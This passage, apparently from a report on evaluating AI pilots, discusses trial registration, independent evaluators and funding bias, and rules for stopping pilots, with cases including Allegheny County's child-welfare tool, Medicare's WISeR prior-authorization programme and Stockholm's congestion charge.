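Some doctors would not be satisfied with any of these measures. Kristensen, in *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?*, interviewed Danish radiologists before the final result, and one chief physician argued that the only outcome that matters clinically is fewer deaths. MASAI did not set out to measure deaths. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), but said that it covered one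 country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Registration could not have removed these doubts, but it did show that the researchers had not switched to interval cancers after looking at the data.

### Whether registration changes what researchers report

Many researchers register a trial and then report different outcomes. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues compared the registered and published primary outcomes of 147 medical trials and found discrepancies in 46. They could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, 2016) describes a later Oxford project that examined 67 articles on medical trials and found that 58 misreported the outcomes researchers had specified in advance. One leading journal corrected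 all the articles concerned, and another published an editorial defending some of the practices.

These studies show that registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Registration is still useful because without the registers nobody could have counted the discrepancies.

There is some evidence that results became less favourable once registration was normal. A 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers might have presented as the main result before registration was normal.

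This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain part of the fall. Ordinary treatment for heart disease, for example, improved over the same decades, which made it harder for a new drug to beat. But a fall from 57 to 8 per cent is large, and registration very likely contributed to it.

Economists may need advance registration less than medical researchers do. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study that found very little sign of misconduct in top economics journals, and none in how authors reported randomised trials. This finding offers little reassurance to the invented city, because its education department doesn't have an academic's reputation for careful research to protect.

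### The price of sticking to the plan

Banerjee and colleagues argue that registration can also do harm, and cite their own work as evidence. In an Indonesian experiment, villagers ranked their neighbours from poorest to richest. They ranked the households they considered early in the meeting much more accurately than the later ones, presumably because they got tired or bored. Breaks might have helped, but the researchers felt that they couldn't change a registered design, even though they could have updated the registration.

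In Pakistan, another team designed payment contracts for polio vaccinators using a registered model of how people weigh the present against the future. The data showed the model was wrong, but the team used it anyway. The contracts still worked, which the paper attributes to luck.

This drawback grows when the product changes every few months, as an AI tutor may. Banerjee and colleagues point out that researchers need to commit to the random draw but not to one exact treatment. If the 30 schools switch to a new version of the tutor in November, the comparison with the other 30 is still fair, though it now measures the effect of a mixture of the two versions.

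The city can therefore amend its registration, as long as it dates each amendment and states the reason and what data anyone had seen by then. With an AI tutor, officials can see relevant data early, because the company's dashboard shows every day how pupils are doing. Officials who have watched practice scores fall for two months already have some evidence of how the pilot is going, even if nobody has sat the June test. The city should let someone without access to the dashboard decide on changes to the outcomes or the analysis.

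Ideas that come up after the results belong in a separate section of the report, labelled exploratory. If the evaluator notices that the weakest pupils gained 0.30, the city should publish that as a question for the next pilot, and the union should not treat it as a finding. Banerjee and colleagues recommend the same separation. Readers may ignore the exploratory section, and a reviewer on the World Bank's blog feared that journal referees would do so and thereby discourage creative work. For a public pilot, this seems a smaller danger than treating exploratory results as findings, because a sponsor has a strong incentive to publicise a good one.

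Banerjee and colleagues also make a more basic objection. If researchers released all their data and readers had unlimited time, nobody would need an analysis plan, because any doubter could run a different analysis. In the invented city, privacy rules would probably keep pupils' records from the union, and few of its officials could analyse them anyway. Banerjee and colleagues say that a plan can work as a contract with partners who have a large stake in the result, as most sponsors of AI pilots do. They also accept that busy policymakers may learn only from trials with short, clear plans. For those readers, one page with the seven items in the table would serve better than forty pages of contingencies.

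MASAI's researchers dealt with changing technology differently, by testing version 1.7 of Transpara throughout and keeping the mammograms so that they could later run newer versions on the same images and compare the scores with the known outcomes. In a separate study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 per cent. The update therefore looks no worse, but the study gives little reason to expect it to catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss. Like the 400 questions for the maths tutor, this kind of test can't show how people would respond to the new version.

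### What a register cannot repair

Registering a poor outcome measure in advance does not improve it. If the British government had registered its Copilot survey in advance, the time savings would still have been respondents' guesses.

Registration also does little to control what a sponsor tells the public. A sceptic would have to look up the plan to catch an omission like the one in the Department of Health's telehealth leaflet, so the city should print the registered outcome, the threshold and the result together at the top of every announcement.

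A register also cannot show whether the figures have been falsified. A city that published a perfect plan in August could still alter the marks the following June, and a union that suspects this will want to know who holds the test papers.

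## Who evaluates, who pays and who can publish

The union would probably find that the city's education department holds the test papers or hires the people who do. Sponsors often answer such distrust by calling their evaluator independent. Independence can concern who chose the evaluator, who pays, who holds the data, who can delay or edit the report, or who gains from a good result. An evaluator can be independent in only one of these ways. All five matter, because suspicion of the sponsor limits how much a success can prove, however large the trial.

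### Ways to lose independence

A sponsor that chooses its own evaluator can get a favourable report without looking for a dishonest one. Several competent teams may bid, and an official who has dealt with them all may prefer the one whose last report was tactful. The teams know this, so a firm that depends on government contracts has a reason to be tactful.

Payment can influence evaluators in a similar way. American agencies rely on "independent" assessors to check the security of the cloud services they buy, but the cloud companies pay those assessors, as Dudley (2026) notes in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose business.

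Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

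An evaluator without the raw data can use only what the sponsor provides. In the invented 60-school pilot, the company holds the records of what pupils typed, and the city holds their marks. If the city sent marks from only 28 of the 30 schools with the tutor, the evaluator could report the gap but couldn't fill it.

Contracts can prevent an evaluation. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent American law school that nearly bought an AI product on terms forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed at the last minute, though it may only have been boilerplate. Delay can do as much damage as censorship, because the sponsor's headlines can circulate before the evaluators publish anything, as those in the Department of Health's telehealth leaflet did.

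People can also gain from a result without formally controlling it. The official who championed the tutor benefits if it does well, as does an evaluator who helped design it or hopes to study the wider roll-out. The union benefits from a poor result if it has already told its members that the tutor is useless, so a city would be right to refuse an evaluator on the union's payroll.

### How much sponsorship changes results

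Medicine has the best measurements of these effects. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They combined many comparisons between company-funded studies and others. Company-funded studies reported favourable results 27 per cent more often (confidence interval 19 to 37 per cent). If 50 in every 100 of the other studies were favourable, about 64 in every 100 company-funded ones would be.

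The company-funded studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks miss some of the bias. For example, a company can run a trial flawlessly but compare its drug with a weak rival.

Rebecca Wolf and colleagues (2020) compared studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, the American government's database of education research. The average effect was about 0.31 standard deviations in studies that a programme's developers had run or commissioned, and about 0.17 in independent studies. They found evidence against the explanation that developers simply make better programmes.

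If the tutor's maker had commissioned the invented pilot, the union could reasonably use this ratio as a rough discount, reducing the gain of 0.15 to about 0.08. Two averages can't show how biased any single study is, so the discount could be unfair to an honest company. It is still a better starting point than accepting the company's figure in full or ignoring it.

### A funder that appoints the evaluator

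For more than a decade, England's Education Endowment Foundation has appointed a separate evaluator for each trial it funds and published the results whatever they are. The developer delivers the programme but does not measure its effect.

The foundation used this arrangement for Aila, an AI lesson planner made by Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that produces teaching materials. The National Foundation for Educational Research evaluated it in a ten-week randomised trial in the autumn term of 2025, with 464 teachers of children aged seven to 11 in 108 schools. Teachers with Aila spent an average of two and a half hours a week preparing lessons, 49 minutes less than the comparison group.

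The foundation also reported results that a sponsor might have left out of its own press release. Teachers used Aila less as the weeks went by, and about a fifth of those offered it never used it. Fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully influenced their planning and teaching. New teachers and those less sure of their subject got more out of it, while experienced teachers often preferred to adapt lesson plans they already had.

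An earlier trial for the foundation, published in December 2024 and also evaluated by the National Foundation for Educational Research, tested ChatGPT for lesson planning. Teachers who used it spent 69 per cent as much time planning as the comparison group, against 76 per cent for Aila, and their use declined over ten weeks too. ChatGPT didn't necessarily save more time than Aila, because its comparison group had to plan without any AI, whereas teachers in Aila's comparison group could use any other AI tool and some may have used ChatGPT.

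An independent evaluator cannot fix every weakness in a trial. Teachers in the Aila trial knew which group they were in and recorded their use in weekly diaries, so some of the doubts about the British government's Copilot figures may apply to the saving. A critic of the government could also object that public money paid for both Oak and much of the foundation's early work. But the foundation published the unflattering findings although it had little to gain from them, which is some evidence that it would have published worse ones.

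Sceptics can also compare a new result with the foundation's record. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) analysed 141 large trials commissioned by the foundation and an American government body, and found an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations. The invented tutor's 0.15 would be unusually good by this standard, which makes the union's narrow sceptical prior look sensible. However, the typical interval in these trials was 0.30 wide, so many of them could not distinguish a useful programme from a useless one. A pilot with too few schools will have the same problem, even if its evaluator is honest.

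In the United States, Accelerate has made a similar promise. It paired independent researchers with companies whose AI tools were already in schools. The researchers followed roughly 21,000 students in fourteen states during the 2025–26 school year. In September 2026, Accelerate said it would publish a synopsis of every study over the next few months, including those with disappointing or inconclusive results. The companies and districts agreed to this before anyone had seen the data.

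A funder that publishes everything prevents the most familiar distortion, in which only good results appear. But a sceptic would need the full methods, not just a synopsis, to check how the researchers chose similar students for comparison. Companies that expected to do badly may also have declined to take part, so the average across these studies probably overstates how well AI tools work in general.

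Most companies that sell to schools face no such test. A government-funded pilot in England set up a board to examine the evidence for educational technology. It found that many firms made claims for their products, but most of the claims were "impossible to substantiate", according to Lucas (2026) in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'*. Such products may still work, but a city that relies on the seller's evidence will usually have no sound evidence to show a union.

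### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, did much of what a sceptic could ask of a sponsor and still ended up in a long dispute. In August 2016 it introduced software that gives families reported to its child-welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely a child is to be taken into care within two years, and staff consider it when deciding whether to send an investigator.

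The county commissioned an ethical review before it started, and then an evaluation of the tool's effects by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. It published both. The evaluation, released in 2019, compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. It found that staff had become modestly better at identifying children who needed help, and that the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case had narrowed.

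Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and other outside researchers (2022) then used the county's records to calculate what would have happened if staff had followed the score alone. The share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Staff who used their own judgement alongside the score had reduced the gap to 9 points. County officials objected that the tool had never made decisions on its own.

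These findings are compatible because Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared staff who had the score with staff who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the score with the score alone. A supporter can say that the tool improved on earlier practice, and a critic can say that only the staff's resistance kept it from doing harm.

Marissa Gerchick and colleagues (2023), including researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, examined the tool's design and objected that it gave a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. They also objected that it counted records a family can never get rid of, such as past use of mental-health services. Early that year the Associated Press reported that US Justice Department lawyers were looking into whether the tool discriminated against disabled people.

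The county chose respectable evaluators and published what they found, but it also decided what they would evaluate. An evaluation of accuracy would not have answered whether a family should carry a mental-health record for ever, which is partly a matter of values. Openness still improved the argument, because both sides could point to specific features and numbers. The invented city could go further by letting the union and the parents' group add questions to the evaluator's brief.

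### Paying contractors from the savings

Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, is running a pilot whose contractors gain directly from one kind of result. Private insurers widely use prior authorisation, which makes doctors ask permission before treating a patient, but traditional Medicare has rarely done so. On 1 January 2026 it began using prior authorisation for more than a dozen procedures in six states, under a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors who do not ask in advance face a review before Medicare pays.

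Six companies, mostly technology firms, carry out the reviews and may use AI to approve requests, but a clinician must review every refusal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays them a share of the money that it does not spend. Medicare's regular claims contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* and the agency's earlier call for applications set out the calculation, which for a refused request comes to roughly

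payment = average claim × (1 − usual refusal rate) × contractor's share × quality adjustment

The payment formula accounts for the usual refusal rate because Medicare's regular contractors would have turned down some of these claims anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average claim is $2,000, the usual refusal rate is 3 per cent, and the reviewing contractor has a 10 per cent share and a perfect quality score. It then earns $194 for a refusal and nothing for an approval, though it has to pay for the review either way.

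CMS has tried to counter this incentive. It audits decisions, cuts the pay of contractors that are slow or inaccurate, and takes back the fee if a patient or doctor wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the contractor's expense. These safeguards are substantial, but some work only if a patient or doctor challenges the refusal. If a third of wrongly refused patients got the decision reversed, the contractor would keep its fee for the other two-thirds unless an audit caught the mistakes.

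CMS also holds most of the data. The contractors report to it on its template, which covers things like how many requests they refuse and how long they take. CMS planned a survey of doctors and patients, with some answers counting towards the contractors' pay, and did not rule out having the contractors run it. It said it would monitor broader outcomes, which might include emergency visits and deaths.

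The public learned about the first months of Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment largely through a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wants stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government, sued for records in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) released about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 in October.

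The October records included letters CMS sent between January and March confronting four of the six contractors, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. It asked the Washington contractor about "denial patterns that raise questions". It also threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio contractor, whose online portal had not opened on time. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

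The letters are evidence that CMS was supervising its contractors, which is to its credit, but they do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. But the state's hospital association, whose members lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, ran the survey, and a Democratic senator published it.

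Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University did not need to ask CMS for data because they could use Epic Cosmos, a collection of electronic health records covering more than 300 million patients. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections for back pain, the most common procedure in the programme, fell by 15 per cent and the others by about 20 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Procedures that CMS had meant to include but never did showed no fall, which makes it unlikely that something else was keeping patients away. The fall in injections shrank from 21 per cent in the first three months to 9 per cent in the next three.

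This is good evidence that WISeR reduces treatment. The researchers could not tell whether the treatment it prevented was wasteful or necessary, which is what the two sides disagree about. The contractors' payments cannot answer that question either, because preventing a necessary operation saves as much money as preventing a useless one.

WISeR was still running in early December 2026, though CMS had postponed two procedures, including deep brain stimulation for tremor and Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The audit office had found in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal it by 50 votes to 46, along party lines (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Senators voted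 before either batch of records was public. Congress may return to the matter when temporary government funding expires on 11 December.

### Evaluation as a legal duty

Ho and colleagues argue that American law already gives federal agencies better ways than lawsuits to find out how a pilot is going. Under the Evidence Act of 2018, agencies must list the questions they need answered about their programmes and plan studies to answer them. Ho and colleagues want agencies to presume that any AI system with serious consequences for people belongs on that list. Procurement rules already let the government inspect what it buys, and Ho and colleagues want Congress to bar the enforcement of contract clauses that forbid testing such systems.

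They also want the money to come from outside the programme under study. Their model is MDRC, a non-profit that the Ford Foundation and federal agencies set up in the 1970s to run randomised trials of social programmes. An equivalent for AI could use a dedicated fund to study tools that agencies cannot afford to evaluate themselves. This would keep the evaluator's income from depending on the sponsor's approval, much as the central fund did for the auditors in Gujarat.

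Much of their own evidence suggests that enforcement is the weak point. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, and none of them appears in its evaluation plan for 2025. Its system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo exceeded all its performance targets, but no target covered false alarms. The federal office that completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists. The newest requirements on AI rest on White House guidance, which the next president can withdraw.

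That guidance also protects an agency's right to share test results internally, but this does little to help sceptics outside the agency. A legal duty to evaluate would help a city's critics most if it came with a duty to publish the results.

### When outsiders struggle

Sponsors have some good reasons to prefer their own evaluators. Outsiders may not understand how a school or a hospital works, and privacy law may keep them from the data. But sponsors often lack evaluation skills. Ho and colleagues point out that the US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five working full-time on evaluation. They suggest borrowing academics for a year or two, which American law already allows.

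Insiders and outsiders can also work together without softening the result. Stanford researchers, including Ho and Martin, joined Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor in a randomised trial of generative AI for staff who handle benefit claims. Staff liked the tool and appeared to work faster than before, but they saved no time compared with colleagues who did not have it. The partners published this result even though they had reasons to hope for a better one.

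The complaint that independent studies are slow is true of some outcomes. No evaluator could have measured interval cancers in the Swedish breast screening trial in less than two years. But the first outside study of WISeR came out less than ten months after launch, because the researchers used existing records. A sponsor can save a good deal of time by signing the data agreement before the pilot starts. Ho and colleagues add that evaluation may speed up the spread of useful tools, because sellers would have to compete on results.

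Opponents who would reject any evaluator are harder to answer. If the union says after the result that the university's researchers were too close to the mayor, the city cannot go back and hire others, but it can ask the union beforehand to name evaluators it would accept. Each side could list five, and if no name appeared on both lists, each could nominate one person and let those two choose a third. If a group declines to name anyone, other sceptics can at least see that its objection is not to this particular evaluator.

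For the invented 60-school pilot, the two sides might agree on something like this.

| What they have to settle | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The city and the union jointly, before the draw |
| Who pays | The city puts the whole fee into an account held by a third party, which pays on delivery of the report, whatever the result |
| Who holds the data | The evaluator collects the test papers directly, and the company sends its usage records to the evaluator and the city at the same time |
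| Who can delay or edit | Both sides get the report on the same day and have four weeks to point out errors, after which the evaluator publishes it with their replies |
| Who gains | Members of the team declare their interests, and none of them may work for the company or the union for two years |

The city could also let its critics analyse the data. Pupils' records would have to stay in a secure facility with the names removed, and the union would need to hire a statistician, perhaps with a small grant from the same account. Similar access would have eased some of the suspicion about Medicare's records, because critics could have examined them without going to court.

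Rival analyses can disagree even when the analysts have nothing to gain. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, because they had made different but defensible analytical choices. The city and the union should therefore agree that the registered analysis determines whether the tutor passed, and use the other analyses to see how much the result depends on the evaluator's choices.

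## Commitments to stop or reverse

If the registered analysis shows that the tutor failed, someone still has to remove it from 30 schools. By then teachers in the invented city will have planned lessons around it, the company will be hoping for a larger contract, and the mayor may have praised it in a speech. The union would be sensible to ask before the draw what the city will do about a bad result. The city can answer with a reversal rule, an advance commitment about which results will end the deployment and who will decide.

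### Why pilots tend to carry on

The economist Scott Wallsten gives a reason to doubt such commitments in the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*. He argues that a policy experiment creates interest groups faster than it creates evidence. Companies, staff and users start to reorganise around a programme as soon as it begins, but sound evidence takes much longer, and people who never agreed on what success meant will interpret it differently. By the time the evidence arrives, those who would lose from ending the programme have organised, so politicians bargain over compensation and redesign and seldom discuss stopping.

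Wallsten also thinks politicians are most likely to call a proposal an experiment when opponents would block a permanent version. Supporters get their programme in return for a promise to sceptics that it will be reviewed.

The main example is an American scheme that lets businesses share radio frequencies with the military. One member of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, called it "one big experiment" that the commission could change if the results were disappointing. In 2018 the commission enlarged the licence areas and lengthened the licences. Wallsten attributes these changes to bargaining among groups that the scheme had created. The technology worked and hardly disturbed the military. Yet in February 2026, more than a decade after the scheme began, a panel of people from different sides still could not agree on how to measure its success.

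One well-chosen example can't show how often this happens, and Wallsten accepts that some pilots do end. Texas closed a health-insurance pilot in December 2025 after arranging other cover for its members. In December 2024 the American patent office let a pilot lapse that it had been extending since 2013. The American cities that tested new letters to residents mostly dropped them afterwards, presumably because few people would miss a letter. The argument is strongest for programmes that people come to depend on, which probably include an AI tutor that 30 schools use every week.

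### What makes a promise to stop believable

Wallsten wants sponsors to commit themselves before these groups form, but doubts that many will manage it. The two sides have to agree on what success means before they can write a decision rule, and they often call a programme an experiment because they can't agree. Even a signed commitment may not hold once everybody has invested in the programme, so a sponsor that means to keep its promise has to make breaking it awkward.

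The simplest device is a sunset date, after which the deployment lapses unless somebody renews it. The tutor's supporters then have to make the case for keeping it, rather than its critics having to prove that it failed. New York's one-year moratorium puts the same burden on those who want to keep a ban. The patent office kept moving its pilot's end dates, so the invented city should limit itself to one extension.

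The date also has to fit the evaluation. Pupils sit the test in June, and the evaluator then needs time to mark it, analyse the results and allow the agreed four weeks for corrections. If the licences ran out at the end of July and the decision came in October, schools would start the new school year without the tutor. This would annoy teachers, though it would suit the September retest.

The rule also needs numerical thresholds, starting with the smallest gain that the city has registered as worth having. The official who championed the tutor should not apply them. The elected school board could, or a three-person panel with one member from the city, one from the union and a chair both accept. The evaluator should stay out of the decision, because whether a gain is worth its price is partly a question of values, and an evaluator who takes sides on that will find it harder to persuade people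 about the gain.

None of this helps if the city can't go back to what it had before. If the 30 schools give away their textbooks, or the city cuts the teaching assistants who used to help with maths, stopping the tutor will hurt pupils even if the tutor was useless. The old service has to keep running, or at least be easy to restart, and the city should include that cost in the pilot's budget.

Finally, the city has to face consequences for breaking its word. Its contract with the company could forbid any payment after July unless the panel certifies that the tutor met the threshold. Officials who wanted to carry on would then have to sign a new contract in public. An early announcement like the one that undercut England's Individual Budgets trial would also be riskier, because the mayor would be promising something the contract did not allow. Publicity adds to the consequences, provided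 the rule is short enough for a local reporter to check.

### A rule for the 60-school pilot

Before the draw, the invented city and its critics might agree on this rule:

- if the estimated gain is 0.10 standard deviations or more, the city continues with the tutor
- if it is below 0.05, the city stops
- if it falls in between, the city repeats the trial once, in 60 other schools, and continues only if the average of the two results is at least 0.10

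The rule's error rates follow from the standard error of 0.05. If the tutor is useless, the estimates that different draws of schools would produce form a bell curve centred on zero. An estimate of 0.10 is two standard errors above that centre:

(0.10 − 0) ÷ 0.05 = 2

If the tutor has no effect, chance produces a result of 0.10 or higher 2.3% of the time and one between 0.05 and 0.10 another 13.6% of the time. In the remaining 84.1% of cases, the city stops. If the tutor's true effect is 0.15, the result is 0.10 or higher in 84.1% of cases, the city stops in 2.3%, and the chance of a result in between is still 13.6%.

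| True effect of the tutor | Continue after the first trial | Repeat | Stop after the first trial | Continue in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 13.6% | 84.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 15.9% | 34.1% | 50.0% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 61% |
| 0.15 | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 94% |

The last column shows that a repeat is worth having, because it raises a good tutor's chance of survival from 84% to 94% and a useless tutor's only from 2.3% to 2.4%. An unlimited right to repeat would give a useless tutor another chance to be lucky with each new trial, and the pilot would never have to end.

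The rule is less reliable when the true effect is near the threshold. A tutor with a true effect of 0.10 is exactly good enough, yet the city would drop it about four times in ten. With a standard error of 0.05, no rule can reliably separate 0.08 from 0.12. Mistakes near the threshold also do the least harm, since the city loses little by dropping a tutor that is barely worth its price.

This rule applies the threshold to the estimate. The union might prefer to apply it to the whole interval, but then the estimate would have to reach 0.198 for the interval's lower end to clear 0.10. A tutor with a true effect of 0.15 would reach that only 17% of the time, so the city would reject most good tutors. Applying the threshold to the estimate is not especially lenient, because an estimate of 0.10 puts the lower end of the interval just above zero.

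The rule should let the panel suspend the tutor at once for events that can't wait until June, such as a confirmed leak of pupils' records. It should not let anybody end the pilot over a bad month of test scores, because a good tutor that had to pass ten monthly checks would have ten chances to fail by bad luck.

### Stockholm's seven-month charge

The best-documented trial that ended on schedule and then went to a vote is Stockholm's congestion charge. Before the 2002 Swedish elections, Stockholm's mayor, Annika Billström, promised that there would be no road tolls during the next term. After the elections, her party, the Social Democrats, needed the Greens' support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge in return. Opponents were furious and called for a referendum, which they expected to win, as Eliasson (2014) recounts in *The Stockholm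 congestion pricing syndrome*. The politicians agreed to hold one, but only after the trial.

From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they crossed into or out of Stockholm's inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. The city set the charge to cut traffic across that boundary by 10 to 15 per cent, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014). Traffic fell by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. The evaluation, which also covered matters such as emissions, road safety and taxis, filled almost 30 reports.

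Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, found that when the city then switched the charge off, traffic immediately returned almost to its old level, though it stayed 5 to 10 per cent lower than in 2005. The rebound strengthened the evidence that the charge had reduced traffic, because a change in the economy or in fuel prices was unlikely to have reversed on the day the charge ended. Switching it off also meant that people voted that September after living both with the charge and without it.

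Fifty-three per cent of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge. On the same day, the centre-right parties, which had opposed it, won the national and city elections. They had promised to follow the referendum, and they brought the charge back in August 2007.

The centre-right also gained from keeping its promise, however. The national government and the region agreed on a package of transport projects worth about €10 billion, and the revenue from the charge went towards a motorway bypass that many centre-right voters would use. It is hard to say whether the centre-right would have brought back the charge without these gains.

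Harvard Graduate School of Design's *Congestion Charging in Stockholm* credits Billström with turning a political defeat into an experiment on which residents would have the final say. The trial had an end date, a decision-maker other than its sponsor, a way to return to the old arrangement and a public promise that would have been embarrassing to break. Its target of a 10 to 15 per cent reduction in traffic was not binding, and residents could vote against the charge however much traffic fell.

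### How many people changed their minds

Accounts of the trial often say that it won over a hostile public, but they differ on how much support there was at the start. The Harvard study gives 43 per cent "just prior to the pilot", which would make the gain by the referendum only 10 points. Eliasson reports the same 43 per cent but dates it to 2004, more than a year before the charge began. By late 2005, support had dropped to 34 per cent.

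Pollsters also treated undecided people differently. Eliasson's main series leaves them out, and putting them back lowers every figure.

| When | Support, leaving out the undecided (Eliasson) | Support among everybody asked (Eliasson) | Support (Börjesson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 43% | 38% | 40% |
| Just before the trial | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| During the trial, spring 2006 | 53% | 49% | 52% |
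| December 2007 | 65% | 52% | 66% |

The third series differs slightly from the other two, and neither paper explains why. But all three show support falling before the trial and then rising by 16 to 19 points once it began. Some of that rise only reversed the earlier fall, which was probably due in good part to anger about Billström's broken promise. Measured from 2004, the gain was 10 to 12 points.

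The last row deserves more caution than it usually gets, because the apparent 12-point rise in support after the referendum leaves out the undecided. Among everybody asked, support rose by only 3 points, and the 2007 poll covered the city alone, where support ran about 3 points higher than in the surrounding county. The share who would vote against the charge fell from 43 to 28 per cent, while the share who did not know rose from 8 to 19 per cent. In that first year, opponents mostly seem to have stopped caring. Support grew later, reaching 57 per cent of everybody asked by 2011.

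Opponents objected instead that fourteen of the surrounding municipalities had held their own referendums and all voted no, and that the combined vote was 52.5 per cent against the charge. Eliasson points out that this total represents the county poorly, because only municipalities with centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition to the charge held a vote. In most of the others, the local authorities thought the decision belonged to the city, according to an earlier conference paper, also called *The Stockholm congestion charges*, by Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2010). The county-wide poll during the trial found a narrow majority in favour among people who had made up their minds.

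Still, commuters from outside had to pay the charge, and their votes had no legal force. They could reasonably feel that somebody had drawn the boundary to get the result, even though nobody could have been sure of the result beforehand. A sponsor that leaves the decision to a vote should settle who can vote before the pilot starts. In the invented city, parents at the 30 schools with the tutor might vote differently from parents across the city, who would pay for it through their taxes.

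### Persuaded or just used to it?

Stockholm is an encouraging example for anyone running a pilot if the trial's evidence persuaded people, but a worrying one if they simply got used to the charge, because they might have got used to a bad policy just as easily.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that the results of Stockholm's congestion charge trial persuaded people. Opponents of such charges often argue that they won't reduce congestion, but people in Stockholm could see that the roads were emptier. The share of newspaper articles about the trial with a positive angle rose from 3 to 42 per cent. Börjesson and colleagues also cite a study of the referendum by Hårsman and Quigley, who found that districts voted more strongly for the charge if their residents saved more time or paid less.

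But Eliasson shows that belief in the charge's effects changed too little to explain the swing in support. Among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. It also rose among people without cars, and from 15 per cent to 53 per cent among drivers who paid often. By 2010 and 2011, belief in the benefits had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high.

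People were also unreliable at reporting changes in their own views. In 2006, 29 per cent said they had become more positive that year, but in 2007 only 13 per cent said they had become more positive in 2006. Drivers also seem not to have noticed about three-quarters of the reduction in their own car trips. A sponsor who asked residents whether the trial had changed their views or habits would have badly underestimated both changes.

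Researchers compared Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge. Attitudes in those two cities resembled Stockholm's before the trial, and only Stockholmers' experience of living with a charge could explain the gap between the cities. Stockholmers may have adapted to the charge, but first-hand experience may also have persuaded them, as they found that the trains did not become unbearable and that life went on much as before.

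The timing of the vote suggests that habit alone did not win it. The charge had been off for seven weeks, so people who preferred the status quo had some reason to leave it off. Persuasion, or at least relief, probably explains much of the rise in support before the referendum. Evidence is less likely to explain why opposition faded afterwards, because belief in the charge's effects did not grow in that period. The vote itself may have helped by restoring the democratic legitimacy that the charge had lost through the broken promise, and the decision to spend the money on roads may also have helped.

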